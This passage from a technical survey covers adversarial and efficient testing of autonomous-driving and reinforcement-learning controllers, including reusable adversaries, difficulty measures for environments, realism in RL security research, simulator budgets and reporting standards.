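Feng and colleagues report that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient. Such large factors are plausible because ordinary sampling wastes more runs when failures are rarer. In some of the tests, a physical car ran the driving software Autoware on motorway and urban test tracks, with simulated traffic added by augmented reality. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) continues this work with dense reinforcement learning.

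Importance sampling reduces random error but can't correct a wrong p(x). If pedestrians step out five times as often as the traffic model assumes, the estimated failure rate in the example will be a fifth of the true rate, however many runs the tester does. Testers therefore need good data on how often dangerous situations occur, including those too rare to appear in most recordings.

### Reusing a trained adversary

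Most searches for failures return a fixed sequence of disturbances, which may no longer cause a failure after a small change to the controller or its starting position. In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019) instead train an adversary that reacts to the current state, so testers can reuse it.

1. Write down the requirement for the controller and the rules for the adversary, such as a maximum speed. Rank the rules by importance.
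2. Let the adversary act for a whole run. If it obeyed every rule, its reward is how far the controller violated the requirement. If it broke a rule, it receives a penalty that depends on how important the rule was.
3. Repeat this from many starting positions and adjust the adversary by reinforcement learning.
4. Stop training and use the same adversary against other starting positions, environments or versions of the controller.

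In the paper's main experiment, an adversary chased a simple hand-written controller across a grid. The adversary trained on a 4-by-4 grid against a controller that could move two cells per step, and then chased the same controller on grids of other sizes.

| Grid | Trained adversary | Random adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 8 of 12 (67%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| 4 × 4 (training) | 163 of 240 (68%) | 7 of 240 (3%) |
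| 5 × 5 | 422 of 600 (70%) | 6 of 600 (1%) |
| 10 × 10 | 917 of 9,900 (9%) | 33 of 9,900 (0.3%) |

*Starting positions from which the adversary caught the controller in time, from Qin and colleagues.*

The adversary transferred well to the 5-by-5 grid but caught the controller from only 9% of the starting positions on the 10-by-10 grid. That was still 28 times as many as the random adversary. Part of the drop may be due to the task, since a chase takes longer on a larger grid. The researchers would have had to compare the adversary with one trained on the 10-by-10 grid under the same conditions to measure how much it lost in the transfer.

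They also changed how far the controller could move in one step. When it could move three or four cells, the adversary caught it from 72.5% of positions, slightly more than in training, perhaps because long steps help little on such a small grid.

Three theorems state when an adversary will keep working. The main one for new starting positions concerns the value V(x), the discounted reward that an ideal adversary would earn from position x. Suppose that this adversary causes a violation by a margin τ from one position, that a run lasts T steps, and that the discount factor is γ. If the value of a new position differs by less than δ, and δ is small enough to rule out broken rules, the adversary will violate the requirement from there by at least

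τ − δ/γᵀ.

With τ = 2, γ = 0.99 and T = 100, a difference of δ = 0.5 still guarantees a margin of about 0.6. With T = 1,000, δ would have to be below 0.00009 to guarantee any violation. The guarantee is also of limited use because, when the adversary obeys its rules, the value of a position is the discounted margin of the violation. A tester who knows the value of the new position therefore already knows whether the adversary will succeed there.

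A second theorem covers adversaries that are only close to ideal. If the learned values are within α of the true ones, and the learned values of the two positions differ by at most β, the guaranteed margin is τ − (2α + β)/γᵀ. In deep reinforcement learning, α is usually unknown.

The last theorem covers changes to the physics or the controller. It requires corresponding states of the old and new systems to start within a distance ε of each other and stay within ε after every possible action. If ε is smaller than τ, the failure in the old system also occurs in the new one. A 10-by-10 grid has no obvious correspondence of this kind with a 4-by-4 grid, so only the experiment supports the results on larger grids.

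Qin and colleagues trained adversaries in CARLA against hand-written driving controllers. In a cruise-control scenario, the adversary drove the car in front, within speed limits, and caused a violation in about 55% of runs. In a lane-change scenario, it caused collisions in 71% of runs after 2.5 hours of training and 76% after 9.4 hours. In a yellow-light scenario, it drove the lead car and, after 2.6 hours of training, caused the car behind to run the red light in 64% of runs.

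The CARLA experiments test reuse of a trained adversary only across starting positions. The cruise-control and lane-change adversaries succeeded from some nearby positions that were not used in training, but some cruise-control failures had no other failures at similar values. The researchers did not apply a trained driving adversary to a modified controller or a different road, where reuse would save the most.

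A reused adversary can make a controller look safer than it is. On the 10-by-10 grid, it failed to catch the controller from 91% of the starting positions, and a tester who saw only this result might think the controller was safe. Any failures a reused adversary does cause are still real, so it is a good quick check after each change to a controller. But when it stops finding failures, the tester needs to train a new adversary.

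### How much cheaper testing becomes

These methods weaken the claim that complex environments take too much computing time to test in, but how much depends on the goal. If a tester only wants to find some failures, the savings are useful and fairly well supported. SimFusion found 1.4 to 3.2 times as many failures as testing in its slow simulator alone did in the same time, and the backward algorithm needed as little as a twentieth of the slow-simulator steps.

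Reductions of this size don't make it practical to estimate a very low failure rate. Showing that a system like TransFuser fails in fewer than one run in 10,000 takes 104 days of simulation, and halving that time would still leave 52 days. A thousandfold speed-up from importance sampling would cut the 104 days to two and a half hours, but only if the tester knew how often each traffic situation occurs and which ones are dangerous for that system.

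None of the methods reduces the compute needed to train the controller, so they don't help in complex environments where nobody can train a competent one. There is also little evidence on learned controllers, since only Biagiola and Tonella tested controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

Each method depends on an assumption that the tester can check by spending part of the savings.

| Method | Assumption | Possible check |
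|---|---|---|
| Surrogate model | The finished controller fails where its earlier versions did | Simulate random tests that the model rated as safe |
| Cheap and expensive simulators | The cheap simulator shows the important failures, or the tester knows where it does not | Rerun random passes in the expensive simulator |
| Importance sampling | The tester knows the true probabilities and draws every kind of failure often enough | Compare the traffic model with new recordings and add ordinary random runs |
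| Reused adversary | The new system resembles the one used for training | Train a new adversary on a few of the changed systems |

Such checks can be quick. If a tester reruns 60 random passes from a fast simulator in a slower one and none fails, then at 95% confidence no more than about 5% of all the fast simulator's passes are missed failures. In the braking scenario of Sorokin and colleagues, 60 reruns would take about half an hour, and if 20% of passes were missed failures, the reruns would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

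## Choosing environments and reporting the choice

Even when each test takes less computing, testers still have to choose which environments to use. They can measure some aspects of an environment's difficulty before adopting it.

### Trying a task with untrained networks

A task that untrained controllers can solve is a poor test of training methods. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu checked five standard tasks for this in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (2020).

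1. Choose a small neural network. They used three designs: one with no hidden layer, one with a hidden layer of four units, and one with two such layers.
2. Draw all the network's weights at random from a standard normal distribution. Repeat this until there are 10,000 networks of each design.
3. Let each network control the task for 20 runs, without any training, and record its scores.
4. Sort the networks by average score and look at the whole distribution.

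| Task | Score that counts as solved | No hidden layer | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 195 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | 90 | 0 | 44 | 96 |
| Mountain Car | −110 | −120 | −138 | −123 |
| Acrobot | −60 | −76 | −77 | −76 |
| Pendulum | −140 | −812 | −870 | −635 |

*Best average score among 10,000 random networks of each design, from Oller and colleagues.*

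The maximum score in this version of cart-pole was 200, and over 3% of the networks with no hidden layer averaged above 195. At that rate, 100 guesses have about a 95% chance of including a successful controller. Oller and colleagues call the task trivial. Their test took about three minutes per design on a 32-core machine.

The distribution also shows what kind of difficulty a task presents. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and it loses a point at every step. Most random networks received the minimum score, −200, so a learning algorithm that makes small changes gets little information about which changes help. This may be partly because the Gym version ends each run after 200 steps. Patterson and colleagues consider 10,000 a more reasonable limit. With the 200-step limit, a network that would have escaped at step 300 gets the same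 score as one that would never have escaped.

A task may be easy to learn even if random networks score poorly on it. No random network came close to solving the pendulum task, but the deep network that Cyranka and colleagues trained averaged −149. The method also works only with small networks, which rules out controllers that use camera images. Oller and colleagues leave open how well their results predict the success of different learning algorithms.

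### The effective horizon

The effective horizon is a more direct measure of how hard a task is to learn. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) derives it from a simple algorithm. At each step, the algorithm tries every sequence of k actions m times, finishing each episode with random actions. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the best average result. The effective horizon combines the k and m needed to find the best action into one number, which is roughly how many steps ahead the algorithm has to plan.

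A task with four actions and 50 steps has about 10³⁰ possible action sequences, but looking three steps ahead means checking only 64. If following each of those 64 with random play is enough to identify the best action, the task is much easier than its length suggests.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on 155 environments from Atari, Procgen and a set of grid worlds. In 104 of them, looking one step ahead and then estimating the value of random play was enough to choose the best action every time. PPO found an optimal controller within five million steps in 80 of these 104 (77%), but in only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

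The original 2023 analysis of the effective horizon covers only deterministic environments. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends it to environments with randomness. Calculating the effective horizon exactly requires a complete table of states and transitions, which nobody could make for a realistic driving simulator. The tester instead has to train a few controllers in the simulator and see whether they succeed.

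Both measures concern how hard it is to find a good controller, not how hard it is to make a good controller fail. A controller can be easy to train on cart-pole and still have a rare failure that is hard to find. To compare test methods, the tester also needs to estimate the finished controller's failure rate by running a pilot study with random tests. Discarding environments based on the pilot's results can bias the comparison, as may have happened with the ARCH-COMP benchmarks.

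### Diagnostic, benchmark and challenge environments

Patterson and colleagues recommend starting in a diagnostic environment, which isolates the problem a new algorithm is meant to solve. To test memory, for example, a researcher might build a small grid where the controller must remember that pressing a button unlocks a reward. The researcher should be confident of the outcome beforehand, so that a surprising result is easy to investigate.

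The next step is a benchmark whose achievable scores are well known. On Mountain Car, an older learning algorithm finds a good controller in about a dozen runs. DQN learns more slowly and ends up with a worse controller, so it has room for improvement. Challenge problems come last. No existing method solves them well, so researchers can report a success without a detailed comparison.

The same sequence could work for test methods. A diagnostic environment might contain a controller with a planted failure, so that the tester knows what the search should find. A benchmark would have published results for random testing, and a challenge problem would be a system in which nobody has yet found a failure. The steam condenser in ARCH-COMP is such a system, though it may have no failures.

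The main weakness of diagnostic environments is that success in one may mean little elsewhere, since the researcher designed it around a particular problem. Published benchmarks have flaws too, and Patterson and colleagues warn against assuming one is correct. They also argue that using more environments isn't automatically better and researchers should have a reason for each one.

### Changing one difficulty at a time

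In most environments, several difficulties occur together, so it is hard to tell which one caused a poor result. MDP Playground, a collection of toy environments by Rajan and colleagues, lets researchers adjust each difficulty separately. They can delay the reward by a chosen number of steps, reward only certain sequences of actions, add noise or irrelevant information, or replace the state with an image.

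In one experiment, the environment showed DQN images of polygons that it had shifted, rotated, flipped or resized. Shifting hurt DQN's performance the most, which surprised the researchers because image-processing networks are supposed to handle it well. They suspected that the number of possible shifts was responsible, and DQN did better when they allowed fewer.

Some lessons carried over to larger tasks. In the toy environment, performance depended strongly on how long the controller held each action. The researchers adjusted this duration in more complex tasks, including the running robot HalfCheetah, and in some cases doubled the score. They also used the toy environments to find a broken component in a published version of Rainbow, an extension of DQN, and confirmed the fault in more complex environments.

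Rajan and colleagues say that only broad lessons from their toy environments transfer, and that these environments probably can't reveal many of the finer differences between algorithms. The environments also leave out the interactions between the joints of a complex robot. Researchers can partly get around these limits by adding some of the same difficulties to Atari games and MuJoCo robots, but those tasks already contain other difficulties, and the results are noisier.

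Separate controls would help a tester learn why one attack beats another. For instance, if a sensor attack works only when rewards arrive late, changing the delay alone would reveal this. But toy environments can't show how common long delays are in real use.

### Problems with a known best controller

On most benchmarks, researchers can tell which controller scored highest but not how much better the best possible controller would do. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by first choosing a score, then constructing physics that make it the best achievable.

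In a one-variable example, let s be the state and a the action, and let each step cost s² + a². The next state is f(s) + a plus random noise, and each later step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The designer chooses 2s² as the lowest possible total cost from s, apart from a constant due to the noise. The equations of Ibrahim and colleagues then give f(s) = 1.247s as one solution, with −0.802s as the best action.

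Without control, the state would grow by about 25% at every step. With the best action, it shrinks from s to 0.445s. The present step contributes s² + 0.643s² to the cost, and all later steps together contribute 0.9 × 2 × (0.445s)² ≈ 0.357s². The total is 2s², as intended.

The same method works with many variables. One family of problems resembles a robot arm, with two state variables per joint, and another resembles a group of vehicles that respond to commands with a delay. The designer can add joints, weaken the motors or increase the noise and still know the best controller. Before accepting a problem, the program checks the equations at many points and simulates the best controller to make sure the system stays within bounds.

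Five standard learning algorithms did very badly on these problems. On the robot arm with varied starting states, TD3 did best, but its cost still averaged about 60 times the lowest possible. With a single repeated starting state, PPO did best, at about 66 times the lowest possible cost, while TD3's was about 1,500 times. An ordinary benchmark would have shown only which algorithm did best. Because the optimum is known here, we can also see that even the best algorithms were far from mastering the task, so attacks on their controllers would have the problem that Nodari wanted to avoid.

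A tester could also attack the best controller. If it fails under the same disturbance as a learned controller, better training for the original task might not have prevented the failure. However, the best controller minimises the average cost under random noise, so a more cautious controller might withstand the attack at a higher average cost.

Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their problems exclude many kinds of costs, constraints and noise, including occasional extreme disturbances. The arm's internal physics also comes from equations rather than measurements of a real arm. These environments are therefore good for measuring how far a learning algorithm falls short, but not for showing that a particular robot is safe.

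### Realism in cybersecurity research

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers on reinforcement learning for cybersecurity tasks such as defending networks and finding weaknesses in websites. They judged that 12 papers (18%) used overly simplified or contrived environments, 15 (23%) made some effort at realism, and 39 (59%) used sufficiently realistic environments.

Two reviewers assessed each paper independently. When the evidence was ambiguous, they chose the more favourable rating, which may make the papers look slightly more realistic than they are. To be included, a paper had to appear in a leading venue or receive more than ten citations a year, so the sample also favours well-known work, and practice in the whole field could be worse.

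An experiment by McFadden and colleagues shows what an easy environment can hide. They trained a program, SQIRL, to break into databases by inserting commands into text submitted to websites. Some websites sanitise this text by removing or altering dangerous parts. They trained one version of SQIRL on sites with and without this protection, and another only on unprotected sites.

| Trained on | Tested on unprotected sites | Tested on protected sites |
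|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of site | 88.5% | 41.1% |
| Unprotected sites only | 88.7% | 29.8% |

*Share of vulnerabilities found, averaged over 20 runs, from McFadden and colleagues.*

The two versions look equally good on unprotected sites. On protected sites, the share of vulnerabilities found falls to less than half its unprotected level for the version trained on both kinds of site, and to about a third for the other version. The harder test suggests that training on both kinds helped, although the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores overlap slightly.

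McFadden and colleagues recommend using the most realistic environment feasible. They also recommend measuring how well random actions do, because the environment itself may make a task easy. In their experiments on disguising malware, random edits achieved much of the trained programs' performance. Of the 66 papers, 15 did not clearly show that learning improved on such a baseline.

### How to spend 1,000 simulator-hours

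Suppose a tester has 1,000 simulator-hours, each search takes four hours, and every method gets 20 searches in each environment. Testing one method in one environment then takes 20 × 4 = 80 hours, so the budget covers 12 such combinations. The tester can compare two methods in six environments. Adding random testing as a third method reduces the number of environments to four.

Six environments are better than four for supporting a general claim that one method beats the other. If the two methods are equally good and there are no ties, one of them will win in every environment by chance about 3% of the time with six environments and about 12.5% with four. Winning in all four is therefore weak evidence of a general advantage, unless the differences within the environments are large.

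But without random testing as a baseline, the tester can't claim that either method is worth using. In CARLA, MORLOT did no better than random testing once both could detect collisions properly. For a new test method, four environments with the baseline are usually better than six without it. Leaving it out to test in six makes sense if earlier work has already shown, in the same environments and with the same budget, that both methods beat random testing.

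Another option is to run fewer random tests and accept a less precise baseline. Random tests are independent, so a smaller number can still give a rough estimate of how often random searches would succeed. If each simulation takes five minutes, 40 hours of random testing provides 480 results, enough for ten searches. Five environments would then take 5 × (80 + 80 + 40) = 1,000 hours.

Twenty searches per method are enough to detect only large differences. If one method finds a failure in five of its 20 searches, the other must succeed in at least 13 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) show how unreliable small samples can be. They ran four learning algorithms 250 times at each of many settings in six small environments, then drew smaller samples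 to simulate 10,000 papers. In Acrobot, where a two-link arm must swing upwards, the simulated papers had the wrong ranking 31% of the time with 10 runs, 22% with 30 and 1% with 100. In cart-pole, 10 runs were enough. Comparing two test methods at fixed settings should be easier than ranking four algorithms that also need tuning, but the number of repetitions should still depend on how much the results vary.

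The budget would be different for other claims. To argue that one controller is safe, the tester should choose the environment closest to its intended use and use the whole budget there. In 1,000 hours, the tester could do 12,000 random five-minute runs. If none failed, the failure rate would be below about 1 in 4,000 at 95% confidence. To argue that a training method produces robust controllers, the tester should train several controllers in each environment and divide the searches among them, because twenty searches against the same controller could show only that this controller is unusually strong or weak.

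Adding a small environment takes very little computing time. If each simulation takes 10 milliseconds, running 20 searches of 1,500 simulations for each of three methods would take 15 minutes in total, not counting the methods' own computing time. A tester could use the small environment to check that the code works and to study rare failures, and save the slow simulators for claims that depend on realistic physics or images.

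If the budget is too small for the planned claim, Patterson and colleagues advise in their 2023 guide running a different experiment rather than a poor version of the original. They compare this to a laboratory that can afford only one rat and so has to choose a question that needs only one.

### What to report

Leaving out a small detail can make a result impossible to reproduce. Patterson and colleagues tried to repeat a well-known comparison of two learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG, on HalfCheetah. They could not match SAC's published average until they started training with 10,000 random actions, a step that appeared in the published code but not in the paper. Descriptions of environments are also often incomplete. McFadden and colleagues found that only 27 of the 66 papers they reviewed fully defined the states, actions, rewards and transitions.

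A report on an adversarial test should state at least the following.

- Why the researchers chose each environment, which others they tried and rejected, and whether they adjusted it after seeing results. They should also publish the full definition and the software version.
- The nominal performance of every controller, with the number of runs behind it. If they discarded controllers that had not learned the task, readers need to know how many.
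- The result of random testing with the same budget, the same range of inputs and the same way of detecting failures.
- Separate results for each environment and controller, because an average can hide large differences. In one cart-pole experiment by Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, about 70% of DQN's training runs scored around 20 and the rest around 250. The average was roughly 90, a score that hardly any run came close to.
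- The budget in both simulations and hours, the number of repetitions, the hardware, and the time spent on training, tuning and preparing the search by hand.
- The settings to which the claim extends, such as the range of speeds, the weather, the adversary's powers and the controllers tested.

For example, a made-up summary might read: "In our four environments, method A caused a collision in 14, 15, 3 and 17 of 20 searches, and random testing in 6, 4, 3 and 16. Each search ran 48 simulations. The controller completed at least 98% of its ordinary runs in every environment. We tested one controller, on dry roads, with an adversary that controlled only the car in front." Readers can see that method A had a clear advantage in two of the four environments and that the study included no tests in the rain.
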